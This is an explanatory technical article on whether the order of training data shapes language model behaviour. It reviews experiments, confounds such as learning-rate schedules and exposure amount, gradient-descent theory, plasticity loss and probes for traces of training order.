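# How Training Order Shapes What Language Models Learn, and Whether the Same Holds for Brain-Like Reinforcement Learners

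## Training stages and what would show that order matters

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train such a model in stages. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) describes each stage as a dataset paired with an objective, which is the quantity that training raises or lowers. Each stage starts from the weights (the network's adjustable numbers) that the previous stage produced. Researchers want to know whether training on the same material in a different order would have produced a model that behaves differently.

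Pretraining comes first and trains the model to predict the next token in a huge, general body of text. Midtraining keeps that objective but uses a smaller, more selected body of text, often rich in mathematics and code. The result is a base model, which continues documents well but does not reliably act as an assistant. The stages that turn the base model into an assistant are together called post-training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of example answers to a set of prompts. Preference optimization raises the probability of the better of two answers relative to the worse one. Reinforcement learning raises the average score of answers the model generates. When a program assigns the score by checking the answer, such as the result of a sum, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

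Direct preference optimization (DPO), a widely used form of preference optimization, has the loss −log σ(βΔ). Δ is how much wider the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities is in the model than in a frozen copy saved before the stage began. The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the constant β controls how far the model may drift from the frozen copy. The loss shrinks as Δ grows.

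The stages differ greatly in size. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole sequence for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens and midtraining used 100 billion, less than 2% as many. The models then trained on another 50 or 100 billion tokens to learn to handle long documents, followed by SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. For the larger of the two model sizes, producing the base model took about 47 days and post-training took about 9.

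Training stages overlap more than their names suggest. Ettinger and colleagues put instructions and written-out reasoning into midtraining to prepare the model for later stages. Midtraining also tends to change two things at once. *ReMiT* (2026) describes it as a stage in which the text gets better while the learning rate, the size of each update step, falls towards zero. If a behavior takes hold in midtraining, the cause may be the text, the falling learning rate, or just that little training follows.

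### The terms, on an invented example

A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way across many situations, such as refusing harmful requests. Suppose a developer has two sets of letters. In one, a shop clerk warns customers about the risks of what they are buying. The other contains ordinary sales letters. A model trained on the warning letters has a disposition to warn if it cautions people about products that no letter mentioned, such as loans or wild mushrooms, and doesn't just repeat the clerk's sentence about ladders.

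Now the developer trains two copies of one model on both piles, with the warning letters first for one copy and last for the other. If one copy warns in 50 of 100 test conversations and the other in 30, the gap of 20 is an order effect, which is a difference in the trained system caused by the sequence of its training material when the content and amount are the same. If the copy that trained on the warnings last warns more often, the result is also a recency effect, meaning that the material that came last had a stronger influence. If the copy that trained on them first warns more often, the result is still an order effect.

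Persistence means that behavior learned earlier survives later training that does not reward it or works against it. Suppose the developer takes the model that warns in 50 conversations and trains it on school arithmetic. This is an example of benign fine-tuning, which is further training on harmless material that isn't meant to change safety behavior. If the model still warns in 40 conversations, the warnings have persisted, but this doesn't prove an order effect. They might have survived just as well if the model had learned them at some other point before the arithmetic.

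A latent imprint is harder to spot because it doesn't show in current behavior. It is a difference between two models that changes how each responds to further training. Suppose two copies of a model both warn in 50 conversations, then go through the same arithmetic course. Afterward, one warns in 45 and the other in 15. The idea overlaps with plasticity, a network's remaining capacity to change under further training, but the two can differ, since both copies may learn the arithmetic equally well and still lose different amounts of the warning habit.

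### Three experimental designs

The simplest experiment includes some material in one model's training, leaves it out of another's, and then gives both models identical later training. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining*, using models of 6.9 billion parameters to study the alignment prior, the mix of aligned and misaligned behavior that a base model draws on when prompted to act as an AI assistant. Synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well made up about 1% of one model's training text, while a baseline model's text had none. After the same SFT and DPO, and with a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the first model chose the misaligned option in 9% of test scenarios and the baseline in 34%. This is evidence that the documents' effect persisted through later training, but it doesn't show that order matters, because the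 comparison didn't include a model that saw the same documents at a different time.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, used a much more tightly controlled version of the same design. They repeated the official 50-billion-token midtraining of OLMo 2 1B, an earlier and smaller Allen Institute model, but replaced 0.135% of the tokens with their own documents. The documents came in 7,814 pairs matched on source, length and difficulty, and a coin flip decided which of each pair to include. The control was the institute's own released run, which used the same data everywhere else. After one exposure, the log-likelihood of documents new to the model rose by 0.0221 nats per token more than that of their held-out partners, or roughly 2% more probability per token. After the full post-training recipe, 89% of that effect remained. The causal evidence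 is among the cleanest in this field, but it concerns the model's memory of particular texts, and a disposition could be more or less durable than that.

Other researchers vary when some material is introduced. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens and began adding safety material (rewritten harmful text, sample refusals) after 0%, 20% or 60% of training. But a later start also reduces the model's exposure to safety material, because starting at 60% leaves 240 billion tokens of training in which that material can appear, compared with 600 billion when starting at 0%.

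Sam and colleagues concede this, but reply that their models did not become steadily safer with more safety material. Under ordinary text generation, the models that started on it 20% or 60% of the way through training often came out safest. This rules out the simple account that more is always better, but an intermediate dose could still be best, which would produce the same pattern even if timing had no effect. Settling the question would require thinning out the safety material for the early starters until every model got the same number of safety tokens.

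Differences in the amount of training material are less of a problem when the smaller amount has the larger effect. Tice and colleagues also trained versions that received the synthetic documents only in midtraining, in roughly a tenth of the amount that the full-length versions received. Before post-training, this changed the models' answers more than the full-length training did. More material cannot explain the larger effect, but the timing could, and so could other features specific to midtraining.

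The third design changes only the order. One copy of the model trains on A and then B, and the other trains on B and then A. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) used this design with safety text and web text. Because both copies see the same documents the same number of times, any gap between them that is larger than the usual variation between runs is an order effect.

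When data has been both selected and sorted, a variant of the swap can separate the two effects. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) tested this on curricula, which present text from easy to hard. The researchers took the text that a model had seen up to its best point in the curriculum, shuffled it, and trained again. Training on the shuffled text worked better than training on a random sample of the full corpus, so part of the curriculum's benefit came from leaving out the hardest text. Training on the sorted text worked better still, and that further gain came from order.

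Even then, it can be unclear which aspect of the order mattered. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) points out that sorting a mixed corpus by difficulty also changes when each source appears in training. A sorted run may differ from a shuffled one because of the order of difficulty, the order of sources, or an interaction between the two.

### Confounds

These experiments confound order with five other factors: the amount of exposure, the learning rate at the time of exposure, how long before the end of training the exposure occurs, the random seed, and the similarity between the training data and the test.

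The amount of exposure can matter a great deal. When Banaei and colleagues inserted scientific papers between 1 and 32 times, the effect on likelihood grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of copies, from 0.0232 nats per token for one copy to 0.7258 for 32. On this measure, if one group in a study sees its material twice as often as another, the effect should be about twice as large even if order makes no difference.

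The learning rate and the distance from the end are the hardest pair to pull apart, because in most training runs they move together. A late document is recent, and the model also saw it at a low learning rate. Looking only at the finished OLMo model, Banaei and colleagues found that early and late documents had left traces of nearly equal strength, as if the model forgot nothing. The saved checkpoints (copies of the model from along the way) gave a different picture:

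| When the document appeared | Peak effect, nats per token | Share of the peak left at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Before update 4,000 | 0.0843 | 21% |
| After update 20,000 | 0.0217 | 82% |

Early documents, seen at a high learning rate, had a large initial effect that mostly faded, while late documents had a small effect that lasted. Multiplying the initial effect by the share that survived gives about 0.018 in both rows. Banaei and colleagues warn that this near-cancellation is specific to their schedule, in which the learning rate fell linearly to zero over about 24,000 updates. They also note that the surviving shares are upper bounds, because the first checkpoint after a document came about 500 updates late on average and missed the peak effect.

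A finding about data order may hold for one learning-rate schedule and fail for another. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) reports experiments that fixed the total computation and the number of tokens of mathematical text, and varied only the learning-rate schedule and when that text appeared. When the learning rate fell throughout training, introducing the mathematics earlier and mixing it with general web text gave the lower final error on mathematics. When the rate was constant, saving all the mathematics for the end worked best. This weakens any claim that the first or the last data has the most influence, unless the claim specifies the learning-rate schedule.

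The recency effect is not always strongest for the last data a model sees. *Straight to Zero* (2025) measured how well finished models predicted each batch of their own training data. Models trained at a constant learning rate strongly overfitted to the end of the data. Models whose learning rate had fallen to zero did best on batches slightly before the end, presumably because the final updates were too small to change the model much.

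The random seed is the number that fixes a run's chance elements, usually the starting weights and the shuffling of the data. Two runs that differ only in their seeds will still turn out somewhat different, and how much depends on what one measures. In the OLMo runs, changing the seed had almost no effect, on average, on the likelihood of documents that neither run had trained on. By contrast, *Testing the Assumptions of Active Learning for Translation Tasks with Few Samples* (2026) reports that shuffling alone caused large variance in translation quality across 100 models, fine-tuned on ten small sets of examples with ten shuffles of each. This is strictly an order effect, but it doesn't help anyone choose an order. It mainly shows how large the effect of a deliberate swap must be before it can be told apart from chance.

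A single training run can also fail by chance. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) includes a 410-million-parameter run in which learning failed for one seed, and a comparison that relied on that run could have mistaken the failure for a real effect. Repeating runs guards against this but takes a lot of compute at pretraining scale. Tice and colleagues trained each variant once, using about 20,000 hours of processor time per run, so their error bars reflect the wording of the test prompts and not the variation between training runs. The drop from 45% misaligned choices to 9% that they found in base models is hard to attribute to the seed, but the rise from 45% to 51% after they added documents about misbehaving AI is much less secure.

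That same rise illustrates the last confound, similarity to the test. Tice and colleagues wrote their synthetic documents around 2,671 of their test questions and held back another 1,503 with no matching documents. The rise appeared only on the matched questions; both models stayed at 40% on the others. The improvement from documents about well-behaved AI did carry over to the unmatched questions, from 40% down to 6%, so a change in disposition is the more plausible explanation there. Banaei and colleagues saw a related problem when training on scientific papers also made other scientific papers, which they never inserted, more likely by 0.0421 nats per token. In an order experiment, if the material that comes last resembles the test, the score may rise because the model has practiced the test's style, without any broader change in how it behaves.

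All of this evidence comes from language models, whose developers can keep the training text the same and change only its order. A brain-like reinforcement learner is a hypothetical AI that would learn the way the brain does, on one account of the brain. It would learn a world model and a value function (its estimate of how good a situation, plan or thought is) from continual experience under a reward function (a fixed rule that scores what happens to it). Its actions would help determine what it experiences next, so it is an open question whether order effects in language models help predict the values it would end up with.

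## Why gradient training depends on the order of its data

Gradient descent, the method behind almost all neural network training, changes a network's weights in steps, each starting from the weights left by the previous one. At each step, the training program measures the loss on a batch of data and computes the gradient, the direction in weight space that raises the loss fastest. It then moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction, to θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the current weights, L is the loss and η is the learning rate. Because the gradient depends on the current weights, a batch produces a different change late in training than it would have produced early.

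A network also usually has far more weights than any one task can determine. Training on a task constrains the weights in some directions and leaves them free in others, so the effects of earlier training can persist in the free directions.

### A model with two weights

The smallest model that shows both facts has two weights and outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Both weights start at 0. Task A has one example, with input (1, 0) and target 1. Task B also has one example, with input (1, 1) and target 0. The loss is half the squared error.

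Any weights with w₁ = 1 solve task A, and any weights that sum to zero solve task B. Gradient descent moves the weights only along the input of the current example, because moving them at right angles to that input would not change the output. Training until no error remains therefore takes the weights to the nearest point that solves the current task.

If A comes first, training moves the weights from (0, 0) to (1, 0). The model then outputs 1 on B's input, where the target is 0, so training on B lowers both weights equally until they add up to zero, at (0.5, −0.5). If B comes first, the model already gets it right at (0, 0), so the gradient is zero and training on B changes nothing. Training on A then moves the weights to (1, 0). If the two examples are mixed together, training can settle only at (1, −1), where the model gets both right.

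| Training | Final weights | Output on A's input (target 1) | Output on B's input (target 0) | Output on unseen input (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A then B | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| B then A | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Mixed | (1, −1) | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The model performs perfectly on whichever task it was trained on last, which is a recency effect. When A comes first, the model retains half of what it learned about A, but when B comes first, it retains nothing about B and ends up exactly where training on A alone would have put it. The A-then-B model and the mixed one perform identically on task B, but on (0, 1), an input that neither task contained, they output −0.5 and −1 respectively.

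In *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022) worked out the general theory for linear models like this one, assuming that one set of weights fits every task. A model that learns two tasks once each forgets nothing, whatever the targets are, exactly when the angles between the two sets of inputs are all 0 or 90 degrees. In those cases, both orders also end at the same weights. Inputs that partly overlap can cause forgetting, and the paper's bound on it after one pass is proportional to cos²θ(1 − cos²θ), which peaks at 45 degrees, the angle between (1, 0) and (1, 1). Forgetting can be much worse over a long sequence of tasks. Evron and colleagues constructed a sequence in which each task resembles the one before it, but most are nearly at right angles to the final task, and the model ends up forgetting almost everything.

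Order would not matter if the last task had only one solution and training on it ran to full convergence, because every history would end in the same place. Different orders also lead to the same result if training keeps returning to all the data. Alternating between A and B takes the model to (0.5, −0.5), then (0.75, −0.75), then (0.875, −0.875), halving the distance to (1, −1) on every cycle, and starting with B leads to the same point. Evron and colleagues proved that forgetting fades to zero under both this kind of cycling and random ordering, although the weights can approach the joint solution very slowly when the tasks are nearly aligned.

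Large language models don't meet these conditions. Many settings of the weights fit the data about equally well, developers stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, and most pretraining text never returns during post-training. Returning to some of the data is not enough. Suppose the linear model had a third weight, attached to an input that is zero in both A and B. If an earlier task C had set that weight to 5, it would still be 5 after any amount of training on A and B. This is the simplest form of persistence, in which old behavior remains because nothing in the later data changes the weights that produce it.

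### Small steps, optimizers and learning rates

In practice a training run takes one small step per batch, and swapping two neighboring steps makes much less difference than swapping two whole tasks. Write g for a task's gradient and H for its Hessian, the matrix that describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. As LeDoux (2026), in *The Order Is The Message*, sets out, a step on A shifts B's next gradient by about −ηH_B g_A. Writing out both orders and subtracting gives

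θ_AB − θ_BA ≈ η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B).

Mathematicians call the expression in parentheses a Lie bracket. In the two-weight model with η = 0.1, one step on each task gives (0.09, −0.01) for A then B and (0.1, 0) for B then A, so each weight differs by 0.01, which is η². *How iteration order influences convergence and stability in deep learning* (2025) includes a proof that the same holds for longer sequences, with the results of all orderings matching to first order in the learning rate and starting to differ at second order.

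In *The Geometry of Sequential Learning*, Sweeney (2026) used the bracket to predict which order of two datasets would give a language model the lower loss on a third, without training in both orders. After one step on each dataset, the prediction was right 98.1% of the time for instruction tuning and 98.9% for DPO. After 20 steps on each, accuracy was 73.1% and 72.2%, where guessing would score 50%. In a separate set of 1,020 trials with a Llama model, accuracy fell from 81.5% at 20 steps to 65.3% at 50. Most of these tests trained only 1–2% of the model's weights, in its last layer. The bracket describes short stretches of training well but predicts the effects of a whole post-training stage poorly.

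*Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?* (Kwapong, 2026) studied complete training runs of several hundred steps per task in small image-recognition networks. The amount of task A that a network forgot while learning task B almost exactly matched the gap in A's loss between the two orders, with rank correlations of 0.96 to 1.00. Kwapong points out that this is close to true by construction, because a network that learns A last finishes near its best on A, so the gap between the orders is the increase in A's loss from training on B. The result is still a useful baseline. Training each task thoroughly should produce a recency effect, so an experiment that finds an advantage for early data needs further explanation.

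The damage that training on B does to A depends on how much the tasks overlap, as in the linear model. On handwritten digits, average accuracy on the old task fell by 1.3 percentage points when each task had its own output units and by 35.0 points when the tasks shared them. The bracket, measured in the first 20 steps on B, correlated fairly well with the eventual order gap when the network had learned A thoroughly (0.68 to 0.83), but much less when it had only half learned A (0.03 and 0.29).

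The η² rule assumes plain gradient descent, which developers rarely use. AdamW, a standard optimizer for language models, updates the weights using a running average of recent gradients, so each batch continues to affect the weights for several steps after it is processed. *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise* (Sweeney, 2026) calculates that by the end of one typical 16-step window, the first batch has had about 82% of its effect on the weights and the last batch only 10%. Position alone therefore changes how much a batch affects the weights within the window, and the order effect grows in proportion to η rather than η². When Sweeney replayed training from a single saved state, halving the learning rate cut the variance caused by order about 16-fold under plain gradient descent but only about 4-fold with a running average of gradients.

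This effect is local, since later steps deliver the rest of the push and reshuffling tends to average it out. But it can still make a comparison between training runs misleading. Sweeney fine-tuned a Llama model of about a billion parameters on two mixtures of mathematics and code, with 25 shuffles of each. The true difference between the mixtures was small. Comparing one shuffle of each would have favored the wrong mixture 43.7% of the time at the highest learning rate and 16.5% of the time at the lowest.

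The learning rate also affects which data have more influence when two stages conflict. Suppose the rate for the model that learned A and then B drops so low during B that training removes only half of B's error. The weights then stop at (0.75, −0.25), and the model keeps three quarters of A. A falling learning rate thus reduces the effect of late data and preserves more of what the model learned from early data, which helps explain why the best time to introduce mathematical text depended on the learning-rate schedule.

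LeDoux reports a much larger order effect in a model that saw every example hundreds of times. A small transformer was trained on addition modulo 9,973 (ordinary addition, except that the total wraps around to zero at 9,973, like hours on a clock) using 0.3% of the possible pairs. All runs used the same pairs equally often. When the order was the same on every pass, the model reached 99.5% accuracy on new pairs, after 487 passes with one order and 659 with another. When the pairs were reshuffled for every pass, its accuracy was 0.30% after 5,000 passes.

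LeDoux argues that under a fixed order the same batches follow each other every time, so their small bracket terms keep pointing the same way and add up, whereas under fresh shuffles they point in unrelated directions and mostly cancel. If that's right, order may still matter after a deep network has revisited all the data, since the network can settle into many different solutions. But this evidence comes from a preprint by an independent researcher, who used a toy problem chosen to have too few examples to learn from on their own. On an easier version, with 26.5% of the pairs for a smaller modulus, models trained with fixed orders learned only about 20% faster, in runs with a single seed.

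### How pretrained features steer fine-tuning

In the two-weight model, later training either overwrites earlier learning or leaves it unchanged. In a deep network, earlier training can also build features, which are internal quantities that the network computes from its input and can reuse. These features can influence what the network learns later.

*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) derives how this works in a diagonal linear network. In this network, each input is multiplied by a first-layer weight and then a second-layer weight, so its effect on the output depends on their product. (The full model has two such paths per input, one for positive and one for negative effects.) The second layer matters because many pairs of weights can give the same product. If an input's first-layer weight is already large, a small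 change to its second-layer weight has a large effect on the output, so inputs that mattered in pretraining are easy to use again.

After pretraining, Anguita and colleagues keep the size of the first-layer weights, reset the second layer to a fixed value, and balance the two paths so that they cancel. The network then outputs zero for every input, whatever it learned in pretraining, so any effect of pretraining on the outcome of fine-tuning is a latent imprint.

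Their main theorem is that when many solutions would fit the data, fine-tuning finds the one with the lowest total penalty. The penalty on each feature grows with how heavily the model relies on it, and pretraining can make this penalty smaller for some features than for others. In one limiting case, the penalty on a feature is its new coefficient squared, divided by the size of its pretrained coefficient. Suppose pretraining gave two features coefficients of 4 and 1, and the fine-tuning data require only that the new coefficients add up to 1. Minimizing the total penalty gives new coefficients of 0.8 and 0.2. If pretraining had given the two features equal coefficients, the result would be 0.5 and 0.5. Both models fit the fine-tuning data perfectly, but on an input that contains only the second feature, one outputs 0.2 and the other 0.5.

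Anguita and colleagues describe the penalty with two quantities. The ℓ-order is the percentage by which a feature's penalty rises when the fine-tuned model relies on the feature 1% more. An ℓ-order of 1 favors solutions that use few features, and an ℓ-order of 2 favors solutions that spread their reliance over many. Pretraining dependence is the percentage by which the penalty changes when the pretrained coefficient is 1% larger. A value of 0 means that pretraining doesn't affect the penalty, and a value of −1 means that doubling the pretrained coefficient halves it. The sum of the two quantities always lies between 1 and 2, so a network with the strongest possible dependence on pretraining cannot also have the strongest preference for few features.

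This gives four regimes. Researchers call training "rich" when features keep changing and "lazy" when they stay nearly fixed.

| Regime | ℓ-order | Pretraining dependence | Best when the new task uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich, independent of pretraining | 1 | 0 | Features that pretraining did not use |
| Lazy, dependent on pretraining | 2 | −1 | The same features as pretraining |
| Rich, dependent on pretraining | Below 2 | Below 0 | A subset of the pretrained features |
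| Lazy, independent of pretraining | 2 | 0 | None of these three cases |

The regime depends partly on the size of the weights before pretraining. Very large initial weights eliminate pretraining's influence on fine-tuning, as does resetting the second layer to very large values. That influence is stronger when the first layer's initial weights are large relative to the second's, and weaker when they are relatively small.

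To test the theory on a deep network, Anguita and colleagues pretrained an image classifier on 98 of 100 classes and fine-tuned it on the other two, repeating this with fifty random splits. Making the early layers relatively smaller at the start improved accuracy after fine-tuning, as the theory predicted, though the ranking of individual settings was not always consistent. They acknowledge that the classifier is far more complicated than the model in the theorem and that they did not control how much the features of the two tasks overlapped. Their experiment measured how well the network learned the new classes, but a language model could reuse its pretrained features heavily and still lose a disposition it acquired in pretraining.

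### Loss of plasticity

Early data can also gain an advantage if long training leaves a network less able to learn anything that comes later. Researchers reported this loss of plasticity more than two decades ago. It differs from forgetting, in which the network loses old knowledge but may still learn new material well.

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, summarize the more recent history. In 2023, Lyle and colleagues found that larger networks were less prone to plasticity loss on synthetic tasks built from images. In 2024, Dohare and colleagues found that it tended to appear after long training on changing data, and sooner in smaller networks. Other groups have seen it in reinforcement learning. Most of this work used small networks and little natural language, so it was unclear whether language models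 had the same problem.

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained transformers of 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting embeddings, on a repeating cycle of eight languages with 5 billion tokens of each. After every cycle they copied the model, trained the copy on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, which was not in the cycle, and measured how quickly its error fell. They then discarded the copy and resumed training the original. They also reset the optimizer at each change of language, so a running average left over from the previous language could not explain the results.

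Every model eventually got worse at learning Vietnamese. The two smallest declined right after the first cycle, while the 83-million-parameter model declined only after the seventh. The largest at first improved by more than 1.5%, presumably because the other languages helped. Larger models declined later, but doubling the size less than doubled the time before the decline. Models also lost plasticity when the languages were mixed throughout, so plasticity loss does not require sudden changes of task.

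These are very long runs for such small models. By the end of the seventh cycle, the 83-million-parameter model had seen 280 billion tokens, while Sam and colleagues trained a model about twenty times as large on 600 billion. Plasticity loss is therefore not the first explanation to consider when a model of ordinary size and training length seems to favor early data, although the slower-than-proportional trend means that size alone doesn't rule it out.

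Plasticity also depends on training settings that a developer might choose for other reasons. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) varied weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. Models pretrained with stronger weight decay gained more from fine-tuning, and some that performed worse than others after pretraining performed better after fine-tuning.

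### Traces of training order inside the model

Training order can also leave a trace in a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in Memory*, fine-tuned a Llama model of about a billion parameters on six sets of facts, making five passes through each set before starting the next. The facts concerned 16,000 famous people, divided among the six sets. They replaced each person's name with a random string so that the model could not use what it had already learned about that person.

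Afterward, the researchers asked the model about each made-up name in a question format it had not seen in fine-tuning, recorded the activations, and averaged them for each of the six stages. In a suitable two-dimensional projection, the six averages lay close to a straight line, in training order. The lines from four separate fine-tuning runs were nearly parallel, which suggests that the direction already existed in the pretrained model.

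The researchers then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of the activations, to tell whether a name came from the first stage or the last. The probes were right more than 90% of the time on names they had not seen. They were less accurate at telling neighboring stages apart. When the aliases were phrases of ordinary words, accuracy for first versus last was about 80%. Results were similar for models from another family, for a lighter form of fine-tuning on an 8-billion-parameter model, and when each example appeared only once per stage.

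Several controls support the claim that the probes detected training order. The probes' accuracy fell to 50%, which is chance, when all six sets had been mixed from the start, when the model had not been fine-tuned, and when the researchers shuffled their labels. To test whether the probes were only detecting greater confidence or stronger activations for recent names, Krasheninnikov and colleagues matched early and late names on six statistics of the activations, and separately on seven statistics of the model's output. At most positions in the text, this matching reduced the probes' accuracy no more than randomly discarding the same amount of data. Measures based on the model's longer answers explained a few more percentage points, but far from the whole effect.

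It is less clear what the trace records. When the researchers repeated one of the earlier stages at the end, its average moved to the most recent position, so the trace does not simply mark when a name first appeared in training. But giving one stage fifteen passes instead of five also moved its average in the "recent" direction, so even here the effects of recency and amount of training are not fully separated.

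The trace was also hard to remove. After 30 more passes through all six sets mixed together, the probes still distinguished first-stage names from last-stage ones about 63% of the time, or 60% with the ordinary-word aliases. By then the model had seen all the names equally recently. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that gradient descent may leave a difference in place when it doesn't affect the loss. The third weight in the linear example survived for the same reason.

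The trace was much weaker for individual training examples. When the researchers put every name in both training stages but varied which questions appeared in each, probes identified a question's stage with only about 60% accuracy, and mixed training removed even this weak trace.

A model trained in two stages could state which stage a new name came from with 79.8% accuracy after extra fine-tuning on that question. This shows that the model has access to the information, but Krasheninnikov and colleagues did not determine whether models use it without such training. Their experiments covered only facts about invented names, which models of at most 8 billion parameters learned during fine-tuning. A disposition such as refusing harmful requests isn't tied to a particular name, and it may not carry a similar trace of when it was learned.

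## The order of data within pretraining

A language model usually makes one pass through its pretraining text, so the order of the text determines how far along training is when the model reaches each document. Developers normally shuffle the corpus, which spreads every kind of text evenly across the run. Researchers have tried sorting the whole corpus, training on one kind of text before another, and holding back a small share of the text until partway through. All of these changed the finished models, but sorting mattered less in larger models, and most of the other experiments changed the amount of some material as well as its position.

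### Sorting the whole corpus

*Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* compares models trained on the same text in different orders. It uses Pythia, a family of open models, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each model trained on 300 billion tokens, cut into samples of 2,048 tokens and arranged either randomly or in ascending order of one of three scores. The first score is age of acquisition, the average age at which people learn the words in a sample. The second is word frequency, which measures how common those words are, on average, in everyday English. The third is verb variation, the number of different verbs divided by the square root of the total number of verbs.

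The scores roughly measure difficulty, since trained models tend to have a higher loss on samples with higher scores. The correlations between score and loss average 0.62 for age of acquisition, 0.73 for frequency and 0.76 for verb variation. But the low-scoring text, which is easier for a language model, contains a lot of program code and markup, so it looks nothing like a children's book. Code and markup score low partly because the scoring software gives a zero to words missing from its lists. The frequency curriculum also starts with rare words and ends with common ones, the reverse of how a person would learn.

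To measure grammar, the researchers used BLiMP, a test that consists of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical. A model gets an item right if it gives that sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. These are some of the final accuracies, in percent:

| Ability | Order | 14M | 31M | 70M | 160M | 410M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object gaps | Verb variation | 54.6 | 74.2 | 77.5 | 76.2 | 82.2 |
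| Object gaps | Random | 42.4 | 55.5 | 63.9 | 75.0 | 83.7 |
| Superlative quantifiers | Frequency | 35.5 | 62.6 | 43.8 | 80.5 | 89.1 |
| Superlative quantifiers | Random | 61.9 | 63.1 | 75.5 | 95.3 | 85.6 |

Some clauses have an object gap, as in "what the boy might take", where "what" stands in for the missing object. Sorting by verb variation raised accuracy on these clauses by 12 to 19 percentage points in the three smallest models, but made almost no difference in the two largest. It also raised accuracy on causatives (one can break a glass but not "appear" one) by 4 to 5 points on average. Sorting by frequency lowered accuracy on superlative quantifiers, such as "at most two", by an average of 14 points. Sorting by age of acquisition did not consistently raise or lower accuracy.

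The gain on object gaps is fairly believable, because it appears at each of the three smallest sizes and then fades. The loss on superlative quantifiers is harder to trust, since it was 26 points at 14 million parameters, less than one point at 31 million and 32 points at 70 million. Another test measures how well a model identifies where "only" permits a word like "ever". Frequency sorting scored 12 points above random order on this test at 31 million parameters, 34 below at 70 million, 17 above at 160 million and 15 below at 410 million. Because the effect changes sign at every step in size, much of it is probably due to chance. The researchers also picked these abilities because they showed large differences, and they repeated runs with new seeds only at the two smallest sizes.

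A recency effect fits the gains from verb variation better than the researchers' suggestion that models met varied verbs early. The researchers sorted the text from low to high variation, so the most varied text came last. Reversing the order in a 31-million-parameter model removed the curriculum's late advantage on eight other benchmarks, which also fits a recency effect. But recency can't explain everything, because the frequency curriculum also ended on ordinary web prose and still did worse than random order on several kinds of sentence.

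Some of the benefit may come from avoiding a breakdown that affects very small models. After 10 to 60 billion tokens, models trained in different orders looked much alike. As training approached 300 billion tokens, the loss of small models trained in random order began to rise. A small model's output layer has too few dimensions to express every pattern of next-word probabilities, and late in training a few directions can dominate its weights. This happened under random order in models of up to 160 million parameters, but the curricula largely prevented it. At 410 million parameters the orders barely differed, and at 1 billion a comparison of random order with verb variation gave no good evidence of a lasting advantage. The smallest model was an extreme case, trained on more than 21,000 tokens per parameter.

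### Training on one kind of text before another

Sorting a corpus changes the mixture of text gradually over training. In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, Harwani and Zheng (2026) studied a more abrupt change, in which a model spends the first half of training on one kind of text and most of the second half on another. They measured what they call primacy bias, the extent to which early data makes later data harder to learn. Because it concerns new learning, primacy bias is closer to loss of plasticity than to persistence.

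The first experiments used small image classifiers. Half of the networks trained for their first 30,000 updates on correctly labeled images, and the other half trained on images with random labels. All of them then trained for another 120,000 updates, three quarters on correct labels and a quarter on a new set of random ones. The narrow networks that started on random labels finished with clearly lower accuracy on the real task than those that started on correct labels, but this gap almost vanished in the widest networks.

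By the end, networks of every size did poorly on the random labels from the first phase. Early training could therefore hold back later learning even after the behavior it had taught was gone. In the narrow networks, many of the units that responded most strongly at the end of the first phase still did at the end of the second. The wide networks generally showed less overlap, perhaps because they had spare units for the new task. But this is a correlation, and Harwani and Zheng leave open why the old units were hard to reuse.

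They then trained language models of 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters. The first half of training used either English or one of four alternatives: code, mathematics, German or Finnish. In the second half, three quarters of the updates used English and a quarter used the alternative. At all three sizes, models that had started on an alternative finished with a higher loss on English. With the roles reversed, starting on English also impaired learning of the alternatives.

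The two groups in this comparison saw very different amounts of English, so the higher loss could simply come from having seen less of it. At 1 billion parameters, the model that started on English received 75,250 updates on English, while the one that started on code received 32,250. Harwani and Zheng reply in effect that each half of training was long enough for the models to largely converge, so the extra English should have added little. But the whole run used only about 1.4 billion bytes of text, or 1.4 bytes per parameter, and language models normally keep improving far beyond that. The image experiments are less vulnerable to this problem because the networks that started on the real task had only a third more updates on it, and the later phase was long.

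The evidence for the claim in the paper's title also comes mainly from the image networks. In the language experiments, models with 1 billion parameters still had the impairment. Harwani and Zheng gave the larger models more data too, so it is unclear from these runs whether size alone would have removed it.

How much models forgot of the text they trained on first depended on whether they saw it again. In the main experiments, a quarter of the later updates still used that text. When Harwani and Zheng removed it from the second half of training in models with 100 million parameters, some forgot much of what they had learned first.

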